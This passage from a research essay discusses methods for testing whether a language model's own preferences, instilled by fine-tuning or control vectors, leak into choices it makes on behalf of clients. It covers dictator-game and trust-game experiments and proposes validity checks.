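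The leak coefficient is then the change in the average error divided by the change in the unprompted choice, here −2/−20, or 0.1. Because the researchers caused the change, a difficulty that affects both kinds of choice can't produce this result by itself. But the estimate is valid only if the training affects the delegated choices solely through the model's own preference. The researchers should ask the model again what typical users want, in case that answer has changed too. They should also train a second copy in the opposite direction, so that any general damage to the model's arithmetic cancels out when they compare the two copies.

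Training a preference into a model is easier than building a test that separates the preference from mistakes. *Distill to Detect* (2026) fine-tunes models to prefer owls or Fanta, then tests whether an investigator can discover the preference. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to delegation by testing whether trained-in beliefs affect advice. A user asks which of two fictional charities to support, one focused on the future and one on the present, and each of the 24 pairs appears in both orders. But the user asks for the model's "honest opinion", so neither answer is a mistake. The random tie-breaks that Betley and colleagues used would supply a right answer, since even a model newly trained to love nightclubs should pick the nightclub half the time.

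Control vectors change a model's preference without training. Cook and colleagues gave models pairs of prompts that were identical except that one described "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "a fair and equitable agent". They recorded the difference in the models' internal activity, which is the control vector, and added a multiple of it while the model answered another prompt. In the dictator game, this moved offers toward zero or toward an even split, depending on the vector's direction. Even Gemma 3, which otherwise always offered nothing, moved toward an even split when the multiple was extreme. The vectors came from the version of the game disguised as a currency trade, so they had captured more than the wording of one task.

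This method was less reliable in a job-search task, where models chose between accepting a wage and waiting for a better one. A vector for risk tolerance changed Phi 4's apparent patience over a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3.

These results cover only the first half of the validation. Cook and colleagues report how the vectors affect models playing for themselves, but nobody seems to have tested whether the same vectors cause errors when a model plays for a client with an assigned goal. One easy test would have the model make offers for two clients. It should offer nothing for a client who wants only money, and half for a client who wants equality. If pushing the model toward fairness raises the first client's offer, the installed preference may be affecting the model's choices for the client.

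A strong push could also cause such an error by disrupting the model. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that pushing hard against altruism increased the amounts a model offered. Extreme pushes in either direction also made the model's choices contradict its stated reasoning, and sometimes made it switch between English and Chinese. A milder push may leave competence intact. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a vector from the dictator game raised investment in a trust game from 16.4% of the player's money to 43.2%, and that the opposite push lowered it to 2.8%. The same vector hardly changed the answers to three reasoning puzzles. The delegation test would need many more such checks, preferably using clients' formulas for goods without familiar names.

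A vector may also change what a model believes instead of what it prefers. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), vectors that made Gemma 2 9B more or less willing to take risks could also change its ratings of how risky real-world events were. Changes to the model's earlier layers affected these ratings most, while changes to later layers had the most effect on its choices. Researchers should therefore measure the model's beliefs again after applying a vector, as they would after training.

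The same approach could test the Preference-Behavior Model. Researchers could train one copy of a language model to care more about the environment, and another to answer 5 too often. A sound estimate should show a changed preference only in the first copy.
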